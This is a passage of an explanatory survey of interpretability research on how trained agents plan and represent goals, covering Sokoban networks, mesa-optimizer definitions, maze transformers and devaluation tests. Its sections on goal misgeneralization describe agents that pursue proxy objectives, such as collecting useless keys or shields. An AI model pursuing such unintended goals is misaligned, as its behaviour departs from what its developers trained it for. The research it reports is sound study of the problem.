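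The account also doesn't fully explain which way a path will grow. When a box and a target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, paths tend to grow towards them instead of spreading in every direction, and the researchers don't know how the network does this. Small changes that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square or reshaping an obstacle, can change the route the network chooses, sometimes for the worse.

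The path channels also do not explain how the network decides which box to push next. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The channels can hold the routes for both boxes throughout, but Taufeeque and colleagues have not found what makes the agent switch from one box to the other.

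## What does the Sokoban network count as success?

The Sokoban network plans by extending paths from boxes and from targets until they meet. If it has a goal, the signals that mark the target squares are the obvious place to look for it, since they determine where the paths end.

### Channels that mark the targets

Eight of the 96 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled mark objects, mostly targets. One channel in the first layer is active on targets and negative on boxes and the agent. One in the middle layer combines targets with squares the agent will visit later. One in the last layer marks only "unsolved" boxes and targets, so it should mark fewer squares as the level progresses. The labels fit these three channels well, since predictions from simple facts about each square had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with their actual activations.

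Like the cheese channels in the maze network, these eight channels mostly reflect what is visible. Facts about the current board alone predict them with an average correlation of 0.71, and adding future moves raises it only to 0.77. The box-movement channels depend far more on future moves.

The location of a target determines where a box's path ends, because the backward paths start at the targets and the target channels help to stop paths from running past them. The network computes the route. These two properties are much of what an outcome target requires.

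There is little evidence for the remaining requirement, that changing the representation alone should redirect behaviour. The published editing scores cover the path channels and the next-action channels, but not the target channels. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues report that ablating the middle-layer channel changed 18 of 20 levels. That channel also carries information about boxes and the agent's future squares, so the result doesn't isolate the target signal.

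A better test would be to write a false target into the network and see whether the agent pushes a box there. Erasing the real target would be harder, because the encoder sends the current board to every layer at every tick, so the real target would keep starting new paths.

### A solved puzzle or four connections?

The network could represent the finished board, with all four boxes on targets, and search for pushes that lead to it. Or it could just connect each box to a target until no box was left over, which would solve the puzzle without ever representing the finished board.

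Two channels might represent progress on the whole puzzle. One, in the last layer, marks unsolved boxes and targets, so it should be blank when the level is finished. The network could easily detect this through the shortcut that sends each channel's average and maximum across the board. The other channel has a single square whose activation stays negative for the first half of an episode and then rises steadily. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively suggest that it tracks either value or time. Nobody has shown that either signal affects which pushes the network plans.

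The mechanism looks more like a set of separate connections, because the network handles each box individually. Bush and colleagues reached a similar view of their own Sokoban network, suggesting that the goal of its search is to find a feasible route from a box to a target. If so, they argue, the network should attempt to plan in any level that has boxes and targets, even one very unlike its training levels.

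Bush and colleagues first removed the agent from the board. Nothing can move in such a level, but in all five of their examples the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. This counts against the idea that the map is only a forecast of the agent's own moves, since there is no agent. It also counts against a strong version of the solved-puzzle reading, because a planner that checked whether the finished board was reachable should have found that no plan would work. In some of these levels, the network later stopped representing any plan, which they could not explain.

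The network also formed connected plans in levels with five or six boxes and as many targets, so its method does not require four of each. This would be expected if it applies the same box-to-target procedure wherever there is a box and a target.

The levels with changing walls test whether the network keeps the same destination when its route has to change. In at least four of the five examples where a new wall forced a detour, the new route led to the same target. But the real target was still on the board and the network kept starting backward paths from it, so it didn't need to remember the destination separately.

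The connections are not fully independent, however. Bush and colleagues think the network has learned that a box fills a target, because it can redirect one of two boxes headed for the same target. They also suggest that it detects conflicting plans either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, because in the levels with a blockable corridor, the arrow on the entrance helped much more in layer 2 than in layer 3. Constraints like these can make separate routes compatible without any representation of the finished board.

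Some of the agent's mistakes also suggest that it aims to place individual boxes. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about the network that Taufeeque and colleagues later reverse-engineered, examines levels that the agent solves only if it first stands still for six steps. With the pause, the agent takes much longer to place the first three boxes, but the time to place the fourth barely changes. Without the pause, it apparently places the easy boxes quickly and makes the rest of the level impossible.

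The post points out that such haste might increase the total reward, because each step subtracts 0.1 points. On ordinary training levels, waiting six steps loses 0.6 points and raises the solve rate only from 99.3% to 99.7%. Solving a level instead of failing it is worth at most about 26 points, counting the rewards for boxes, the bonus for finishing and the step penalties of a failed episode that runs to the time limit. The higher solve rate is therefore worth about 0.1 points per level. An agent that cared only about the total reward would also skip the wait, so the network's greedy mistakes don't show that it values boxes separately.

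### Path strength as a value

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels contain a measure of success as well as a plan. They compare the activations to a *value function*, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect. Since each activation belongs to a square and a direction of movement, the closest standard equivalent is an action-value function:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

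Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The activations are comparable to a value function because of how the network uses them. It picks the direction with the strongest activation on a box's square, just as an agent with a value function would take the action with the highest value. Negative activations spread back along a path from an obstacle, discouraging that route. Any other part of the network can favour or discourage a route by adding to or subtracting from its activations.

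Further evidence that negative activations spread along paths, beyond the single dead-end level, comes from a test on 512 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found moments when a path was about to lose more than half its strength on a square next to a negative activation. When they made that activation positive, the path survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions.

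Taufeeque and colleagues find two differences between these activations and a value function that matched the training reward. The activations don't include the penalty for each step, and the network's usual preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow rather than from comparing their lengths.

The step penalty depends on the network. Taufeeque and colleagues give it as 0.1, whereas Bush and colleagues used 0.01. Bush and colleagues also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, which further increases the value of short routes relative to long ones. Suppose one box remains, and the agent can push it to the last target in either 7 or 13 moves. The final push earns 11 points, 1 for the box and 10 for the level. With their discount and step penalty, the short route is worth about 9.1 and the long one about 7.5. Only about 0.05 of this difference comes from the step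 penalty, so an accurate value function would assign the short route a clearly higher value even without it.

The path activations also differ from the output of the network's value head. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, it could take the remaining distance into account only after the network had formed its plan. As in Leela, different parts of the network may estimate success and choose the move.

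### A race between two routes

The simplified corridor from the previous section shows how a network can select short routes without measuring their length. Suppose a box has two routes to the same target, one with 7 squares to mark and the other with 13. Both routes begin with one marked square at each end, and the marking spreads inward from each end by one square per tick.

| Tick | Short route, squares marked | Long route, squares marked |
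|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 13 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 13 |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 13 |
| 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 13 |
| 7 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 13 |

The short route is complete three ticks before the long one. By the seventh tick, the signal from the target has travelled back along the short route to the box. If the signal keeps 80% of its strength at each square, it raises the activation for the short route's direction from 1.00 to 1.26. The long route's direction is still at 1.00, so the short route's direction wins the competition on the box's square, without the network counting squares or subtracting a penalty.

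If the choice depends on which route is completed first, the network should choose a longer route that has a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with routes of length 7 and 13. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both then reached the target, but the longer route arrived with higher activation and suppressed the shorter one, and the agent took the longer route. When they instead left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

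Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network's "true value" in this case is to pick a valid plan that is closer to completion, whatever its length. The experiment shows that the network can choose a route that would earn a lower training reward. But it used only one level, with a starting state that might never occur in normal play.

The broader statement that the path activations "do not capture plan length at all" also seems too strong. Activations lose part of their strength on every square of a path, much like a discounted reward. In the simplified example, the target's signal would add 0.26 to the box's square along the short route but only 0.07 along the long one, even if the long route had time to finish. Writing most of both routes in by hand probably removed this disadvantage. So length may affect a path's strength in normal play, although the network has no separate term for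 it.

The race would also explain why Bush and colleagues' network switched to a newly opened shorter route in only three of five examples. The network switched in both examples where the wall disappeared after the first step, and in one of the two where it disappeared after the second. It kept the old route in the one example where the wall disappeared after the third step, perhaps because that route was already complete and strong enough to suppress the new one. Five examples can't establish this, but a researcher could easily test it by removing the same wall at different times.

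### Is this a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that meets this description, and its *mesa-objective* is the standard it uses to select among the options. They distinguish this from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The race between routes shows how the two can differ. Someone watching the Sokoban agent in ordinary levels might infer that its objective is to find short solutions, when its internal standard is closer to selecting the first route to form a strong connection.

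Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They add "agentic" to distinguish their network from an earlier proposed example, in which transformers fit a simple statistical model to data in their input. They cite the network's planning process and learned value function as evidence, and describe the differences between that value function and the training reward as benign. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, they still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

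The dispute began before anyone had worked out how the network worked. *Pacing Outside the Box* had already called it a clear-cut mesa-optimizer, mainly because it solved more levels when given extra time. One reader agreed that this type of network had long seemed one of the best examples. Another asked whether the extra time might just allow more elaborate processing of the current board, as in a deeper network, and noted that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search. A third doubted that the agent would behave as a utility maximizer. A member of the team called the network a really good candidate and said it remained to be seen how good.

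The later work on the mechanism partly answers the second reader. During the extra ticks, the network extends paths, erases failed ones and settles conflicts, so it does more than extract features from the board. But a deep enough network without memory could carry out the same steps in successive layers. Whether the steps count as search depends on what the network compares when it carries them out.

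Taufeeque and colleagues' slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best according to some criterion. The network doesn't fully meet this definition because it doesn't score whole plans. Its activations compete square by square, usually over the route of one box, and nobody has found a score for a complete solution with all four boxes. The paper's appendix also says a search algorithm needs a representation of states, and this network has no representation of the whole board after a push. Bush and colleagues are more willing to call the process search, since their network seems to form routes, reject infeasible ones and adjust those that conflict.

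The network's objective is only partly separate from its planner. The target squares have their own channels, but the same kernels that extend paths also determine which path becomes stronger. The network stores no step penalty that a researcher could adjust, so making it favor short routes more strongly would require changing how paths grow or compete.

Whether someone could swap the network's goal depends on how different the new goal is. Each new level gives the network new destinations, and the same planner handles them. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban network's range is wider only in that it can connect several boxes and targets at once. It has no known place to store a different kind of goal, such as putting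 one particular box on one particular target.

The Sokoban network has a good claim to be a mesa-optimizer under the slides' looser definition, which covers any AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. Its claim is weaker under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the network selects among possible routes but the standard it applies is mostly implicit in how the routes grow. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

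## Do other trained agents show the same things?

Most of what researchers know about planning in Sokoban networks comes from one design, a DRC with three layers and three ticks per move. To find out how much the design matters, Bush and colleagues trained several other networks on Sokoban and one DRC on a different game.

### Sokoban with other networks

Two of the networks were DRCs of other sizes, each trained for 100 million moves. One has a single layer that runs nine times per move. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels, but standing still for five steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. The other has nine layers that run once per move, like an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% from standing still. Probes decoded maps of future moves from both networks. In the nine-layer one, box pushes were easy to decode in layers 6 to 8 and the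 agent's own moves only in layers 8 and 9, which fits the earlier evidence that box routes come before the agent's own route.

A bigger change was to use a ResNet, a feed-forward network. It has no memory to carry a plan from one move to the next, so it would have to build a new one from the board each time. It has 24 blocks, each of which adds the result of two convolutions to its own input. The probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about block 10, and those for the agent's moves up to about block 16. The blocks may therefore serve the same purpose as ticks in a DRC. But the map showed a successful plan by block 10 in only two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate.

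Editing the ResNet's map also redirected the agent and the boxes, once the researchers multiplied the edits by 4. The edits worked very well at the first block, although the probes were more accurate at later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network drafts a plan in its first block and then refines it. Alternatively, the edits may have changed what the network detected on the board rather than its plan. The agent never enters a wall, so early in the network, the vector for "never" may have much the same effect as a wall. A researcher could check this by comparing activations in later blocks of the edited network with those of the unedited network on a board with real walls on the same squares.

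### A maze with ghosts

The other game was Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. When the agent eats a power pill, the ghosts flee, and the agent can eat them for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with the main design on this game for 250 million moves.

The researchers found little sign of the agent-direction map from Sokoban. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would visit within its next 16 moves. The directions were harder to decode from single squares, and the F1 scores were fairly low. They did not edit the activations, so nobody knows whether the agent uses this map.

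The decoded paths often seemed to lead to a power pill or, when the ghosts were edible, to a ghost. If the network plans as far as such a target, a fixed limit of 16 moves would match its plans only roughly, which could explain the low scores. The same network would also be switching between kinds of destination, which Sokoban never requires. That would make this network a good place to look for an outcome target, but so far the evidence is a few illustrated episodes.

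The first probe failed in Mini PacMan because it tested for the wrong thing, and AI research agents had the same trouble with Sokoban. In the rediscovery experiment by Du and Chung, the agents worked in Station, a simulated research community without internet access where they run experiments and publish papers for one another. They were better at decoding future moves than at explaining how plans form or editing those plans.

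Two other AI research systems recovered only between 6.1% and 19.2% of Bush and colleagues' findings, partly because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe. Station's score fell from 75.8% to 57.9% without two features that encourage agents to persist with a line of research and reassess it. The drop was largest for the findings from edits.

This is a partial replication, but it used the same type of agent, and Chung also co-wrote the original paper. The underlying language models date from 2026 and may have been trained on that paper. But recall of the paper can't explain the whole result, because the weaker systems used some of the same models.

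### Mazes written as text

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each example listed connected squares in random order, followed by a start, a target and the shortest path between them. Each square had its own token, and the input's format didn't indicate which squares were neighbours, so the networks had no built-in grid. After training, the networks had to write the path themselves.

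In the larger of the two main networks (9.6 million parameters), linear probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from activations at a single token, the marker just before the path. The probes were most accurate in the second layer. In the smaller network, one attention head took information mainly from squares one open step from the current one. Another head attended to the marker that follows the target, perhaps to help later layers find the target. These findings are all correlational.

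These networks can write a path to the target without having found a real route. On new 6×6 mazes with a single route between any two squares, the larger network's path reached the target in 99.2% of mazes but avoided going through walls in only 84.0%. So in at least 15% of mazes, it reached the target by going through a wall. The smaller network, which had trained only on mazes without forks, did this in at least 57%. The target strongly affects what these networks write, but they may simply have learned that a path ends with the name of the target square.

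*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports the missing causal test for the maze layout. The two transformers tested had about 19 million parameters each and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. To find features to edit, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features, much like the substitutes for BT4's layers. In one network, each connection between squares had its own feature. The other network used two features per connection, one for that particular connection and one that was active for connections in general.

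The researchers then switched connection features on or off in 200 mazes per connection and checked whether the network output the path for the altered maze. Adding a connection usually worked better than removing one. In the network with two features per connection, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. Removing a connection always failed because the test mazes had more connections than that network could read. The network could still use an extra connection when the researchers added it directly to the activations.

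These edits are like opening a passage in the mouse's maze. They change the network's information about the maze, and the network finds a route that fits. Spies and colleagues did not edit the target, so the experiment is evidence that a map guides the network's path, but not that the network has an outcome target.

### Backwards through a tree

The Sokoban network extends some of its paths backwards from the targets. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a similar method in a transformer, although neither the network nor its problem has a grid. The transformer has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It reads the connections of a tree in which every node except the root has one parent, and must write the path from the root to a given goal node.

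In a tree, suppose the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. To reach F from A, a solver has to guess between B and C, but if it starts at F it can follow each node's only parent, first to C and then to A. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) therefore treats the goal-to-root path as something a network must find first and then reverse.

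Brinkmann and colleagues found that the transformer first copies each connection's parent to the position of its child. It then starts at the goal and moves up one level per layer. With six layers, it can't trace the whole path from a goal more than five steps away. In those cases, it also works backwards from other nodes in parallel, which produces pieces of path that may include the correct next step, and it guesses if this is not enough.

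The mechanism depends directly on the goal, since it starts at the goal node and climbs the tree from there. But it doesn't compare possible outcomes, because only one path leads up from any node in a tree. The Sokoban network has a harder problem, because many routes can lead back from a target and some of them block other boxes.

### Agents that receive a goal

Some agents get a goal as a separate input, so their designers have already built in a place for it. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent of this kind that learns without any reward. It represents each state s as a list of numbers ψ(s), and each state and action together as another list, φ(s, a). Training makes φ(s, a) similar to the representations of states that tend to follow. Given a goal g, the agent chooses among its actions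 with probability

π(a | s, g) ∝ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g) / τ)

where τ sets how random the choice is. If training has worked perfectly, φ(s, a) is the average of ψ over the states that follow, with sooner ones counting for more. Then

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f) · ψ(g)]

where s_f is one of those future states. So although the training objective is to reach the goal, the agent in effect favours actions that lead to states *represented* like the goal. If another place has a very similar representation, the agent should go there too.

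Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze of four rooms. When they gave a patch in one room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often. Even on runs that reached the real goal, it often went to the patch on the way. When they gave a whole room the negative of the goal's representation, the agent avoided the room and found other routes to the goal. In another experiment, the agent started near the goal and headed for the closest region that resembled the goal in its representations, even when the real goal was a shorter walk away.

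This is closer to an outcome target than anything in the maze, chess or Sokoban networks. The goal has its own representation, the agent compares future states with it, and changing the comparison attracts or repels the agent without specifying a route. By contrast, nobody has found an edit that makes the cheese-seeking mouse avoid cheese. However, the researchers kept some of the altered representations in place during training, so the agent had time to learn a response to them. The result also can't show that training creates a goal on its own, because the algorithm supplies one and requires the agent to compare states with it.

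An agent can depend on its goal input without needing much information in it. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied simulated bodies that learn to move through mazes from a fixed set of recordings. Using two learning algorithms, they compared goals described by their exact walking distances from up to 256 landmarks with goals described by a learned approximation. The exact distances made no clear difference in six of nine comparisons, raised the success rate in two (by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points), and lowered it in one (by 8.2 points).

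The researchers then corrupted the exact distances. At the worst setting, the corrupted distances to far-off goals had a correlation of −0.41 with the true ones, so they were partly in reverse order. Success in a large maze fell by only 6.4 points with one algorithm and 5.1 with the other, and neither drop was statistically clear. Giving the agent a more detailed encoding of its own position raised success in that maze from 32% to 84% with the first algorithm.

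The goal may still be important to the agent despite these results. The corruption was fixed throughout training, so each goal had its own consistent code, and the policy could learn what to do for each code as if it were a name. A goal representation may therefore work well with little or no information about how to reach the goal, as long as the rest of the network has learned what the representation refers to.

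### A language model on a grid

A language model receives its goal in a prompt. Arghal and colleagues also probed GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes went after a useless key, while it moved through text grids. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and then chose a move. The researchers probed a few tokens just before and after the reasoning.

Before the agent began reasoning, a small neural network trained as a probe correctly labelled up to 75.7% of squares as agent, goal, wall or open. A linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly on the same grids, so the information is less accessible than in the Sokoban networks. The neural network probe found the true goal square in 83% to 99% of cases but usually marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. When it was limited to one square, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on 15×15 grids.

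After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and it became worse at locating the goal. The accuracy of probes for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the grid to selecting an action. It may not need to keep the goal's location at these tokens, because it can still attend to the grid and its written reasoning.

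There is weak evidence of longer plans. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, since routes to a goal often repeat the same direction. Arghal and colleagues also found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. That could mean the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid. Overall, though, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

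The causal evidence is preliminary. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was on another square. This changed the model's choice of move only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. The first is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, and the second is close to replacing its answer. Patching a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. So a probe can read the goal's location from those tokens, but nobody has shown that the model uses it there.

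### What depends on the grid

Storing a plan square by square probably depends on the network's architecture. The ResNet has no memory, but it keeps a grid of activations from its first block to its last, so its design is not very different in this respect. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that their probes assume information about a square is at the matching position in the network. They expect this to hold for some convolutional agents that play Atari games, but not for networks without a spatial layout, such as many that control simulated robots. The text-reading transformers still represent the maze, but they store its connections at punctuation marks and gather the layout at a single token.

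Whether a network works backwards from the goal seems to depend more on the task. Convolutional networks that play Sokoban do this, as does a transformer that reads trees, and in both cases the input shows where the path must end and which steps are possible. In chess, the board determines which moves are legal, but the player has to discover which final position to aim for.

Across networks with different designs, probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where the network uses a plan or goal. In the ResNet, edits worked well at the first block, although probes were more accurate later in the network. In the nine-layer DRC, probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate at layer 8, but editing box routes worked much better at layer 6. In the language model, editing a single layer where probes could find the goal had no effect.

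## Could a network with no goal produce the same evidence?

A network without a goal could produce many of the same probing and editing results. A signal that steers the agent when edited might only record where an object is, or the edit might work through a pathway the network does not normally use. A decoded plan might be a prediction of what the agent will do out of habit, and many small rules might together look like one procedure.

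### Where the cheese is, or what it is worth

Moving the activation in the maze network's cheese-tracking channels cannot show whether they represent a place to reach or only record where the cheese is, because the mouse should follow the activation either way. The best reply is that training never required the network to distinguish the two, since reaching the cheese earned the same reward in every maze and one signal could serve both purposes. But this reply holds only while reaching the cheese is rewarded. If the cheese became harmful, a signal representing the target should move or disappear, while one that only records the cheese's location should stay on its square.

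To separate the two readings, researchers need an agent for which an object's location and its worth vary independently. Suppose every maze contains cheese and an apple, and the colour of the border shows which one earns a reward. The network would have to detect both objects and represent which one is rewarded. Researchers could then take a maze whose border marks the cheese and patch in the signal for the other colour. If the mouse went to the apple while both location signals stayed the same, the patched signal would represent which object is worth reaching, not where it is.

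*Neural networks with motivation* (2019) describes a recurrent network that receives a cue and the agent's current motivation as separate inputs, and learns to predict the value of what is coming. An experimenter could change the value such a network predicts from a cue by changing the motivation input, without retraining. But the designers built in this separation, so it does not show that training on an ordinary game would produce one.

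### Activations that never occur in play

The single activation that redirects the mouse only crudely imitates the effect of real cheese, and it might work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how an edit can mislead in this way. A small network of the kind it analyses has three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero. The third also copies the input. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it normally depends only on the third unit.

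Now run the network on an input of 1, and patch in activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is exactly what it would be if the patched direction carried the input. But the edit left the third unit unchanged and worked by activating the second unit, which is zero in every normal run. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later computation doesn't use, then patch again. Here the effect disappears, because the second unit is zero in both runs. Another check is to measure how much the network's activations normally vary along the remaining part.

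The maze study provides good evidence against this objection. Mini and colleagues also replaced whole channels with activations from other real mazes, and the mouse's move changed far more often when the cheese was in a different place in those mazes. Each replaced channel then contains values from a real maze, although its combination with the other channels may be new. In Sokoban, edits to individual channels also worked better than edits based on probes. A researcher could test the single-activation edit directly by putting real cheese on the marked square and comparing the later layers' activations with those from the edited run. If the edit works through the normal route, the activations from these two runs should be much more alike than those from two mazes with cheese in different places.

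However, this reply makes the percept objection harder to answer. The more closely an edit reproduces the effect of real cheese, the less it can add to what moving the cheese would show. To test whether the cheese's value affects the mouse's behavior, an experimenter has to change that value without moving the cheese.

### Devaluing the cheese

In the *devaluation test*, psychologists make an animal's reward unpleasant and see whether the animal keeps working for it out of habit. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how researchers can also use the test on rats that run mazes for food.

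*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* includes a control that a neural-network version would also need. Before the test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour its lever had earned or a different one. If fullness alone reduced pressing, the mice should press less in both cases. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour the lever had earned than after drinking the other one, so the drop was specific to that outcome. In a network, the equivalent control would show that an edit had lowered the value of cheese to the agent and not just damaged its ability to move.

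Unlike a rat, the trained maze network cannot adjust to a loss in the cheese's value, because its weights are fixed, it has no memory, and reward is not one of its inputs. It would keep approaching the cheese whether or not it had a goal, so the result would not show whether it had one.

One way around this is to make an object's worth depend on something visible. Langosco and colleagues did this in a game called Keys and Chests, though they did not describe it as devaluation. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made the surplus keys worthless. The agent, which was not retrained, routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

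*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to this game and explains why the ratio of keys to chests matters. An agent that values keys for themselves behaves much like one that values only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours for keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. The earlier agent therefore failed a rough devaluation test, but this shows only that it wasn't collecting keys for the sake of chests. It may have had a habit of picking up keys, or keys may have become a goal in themselves.

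Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a similar experiment on a grid with apples, monsters and shields. Apples earn a reward, and a shield is useful only while there are monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. In that later period, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

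The agents with longer training seem to pass, but they had already experienced boards without monsters, so a habit of ignoring shields on such boards would be enough to pass. In the animal test, the rat has never before chosen whether to run towards food that makes it ill, so it can't have learned a habit for that situation.

Nobody appears to have run a full devaluation test on the maze network, Leela or the Sokoban agents. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, proposed a version for AI agents but did not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both without feedback. Because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, they would also silence the pathway from cue to response. With that pathway silenced, the agent should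 respond to the devaluation if a strong habit had been overriding what it had learned about the outcome.

A Sokoban version could use red and blue targets, with more targets than boxes. After normal training, the agent would go through a second phase in which it starts one push away from a red target and receives a penalty for making that push. Researchers would then freeze the weights and test the agent on full levels. If its plans led to blue targets from the first moves, the lower value of red targets would have affected the whole plan. But the second phase might simply have weakened the network's response to red everywhere, because a convolutional network uses the same weights on every square.

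Passing would not show that an agent works out consequences at the moment of choice either. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses agents that store a forecast of which states tend to follow each action. They calculate an action's value as

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

where M is the stored forecast of how often state s′ will follow, with later visits counting for less, and R is what that state is worth. Suppose turning left leads to cheese worth 10 and turning right leads to nuts worth 4, with a forecast of 0.9 for each. The values are 9 and 3.6, so the agent turns left. If the cheese's worth falls to zero, the agent turns right at once, without any search.

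Now suppose the rewards stay the same but the corridors cross over further on, and the agent learns this by exploring only the far end. Its stored forecast for the first turn is out of date, so it still turns left. An agent that planned with a model of the maze would turn right. The agent with the stored forecast would still have an outcome target, since changing R alone redirects it, but it would not be searching.

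### Forecasts and unused values

Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's route by editing its internal map, so the map influences where the agent goes. But an agent that stores the first workable route it finds and follows it without evaluating where it leads could produce the same result.

A network may represent how good its options are but choose on another basis. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) report this in three language models that had to find a goal on a 5×5 grid. The models saw only adjacent squares but could remember earlier ones. The researchers defined a move's value as the negative of the remaining distance to the goal on the map known so far, and trained linear probes to read the values of all four moves. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse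 happened in at most 1.8%.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers then compared activations for matched grids that differed only in whether one square was blocked, learned how the activations changed when the moves' values changed, and used those changes as edits. These edits influenced the models' choices more consistently, mainly in later layers. When the probe selected which move to favour, the weakest model's success rate on 100 unseen maps rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two gained 6 and 9 percentage points.

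However, the probe may be computing part of the evaluation itself. The models' activations also contain the map, so a probe trained on correct distances might combine the goal's direction with nearby obstacles into a value that the model never computes. Such a probe could often rank moves correctly even when the agent had to go around an obstacle, so the probe's success in those cases doesn't rule this out.

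The finding is a reason not to assume that a value decoded from a game-playing network is the basis of its choices. Leela's forgotten puzzles already show that look-ahead can support a winning line while Leela plays a different move. In Sokoban, a better test of evaluation would give the map two routes of equal length and strength, one of which traps another box. A network that evaluates plans by their consequences should reject the trapping route across many unfamiliar levels, even when researchers have written it into the map first, whereas a network that follows the strongest connected route should often keep it.

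### A bag of heuristics

Many small rules could also reject most bad routes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic in a similar way. They used activation patching to trace how Llama3-8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and the team matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

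Four invented rules show how this can work without a subtraction procedure. "Between 150 and 180" leaves 31 candidates, and "even" reduces those to 16. "Ends in 8" then leaves 158, 168 and 178, and "between 140 and 160" leaves only 158. In the real model, each rule adds to the scores of numbers instead of eliminating them, and the model outputs the number with the highest score.

When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer less support, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues also mention separate work which found that a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game uses many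 heuristics.

Patching alone would not distinguish a general procedure from a collection of separate rules for familiar layouts, because removing important parts damages both. The best evidence for a general procedure comes from the Sokoban network. The same kernels extend paths all over the board, and strengthening the network's weights let it solve levels much larger than those in training. There is no obvious reason why separate rules would improve in this way.

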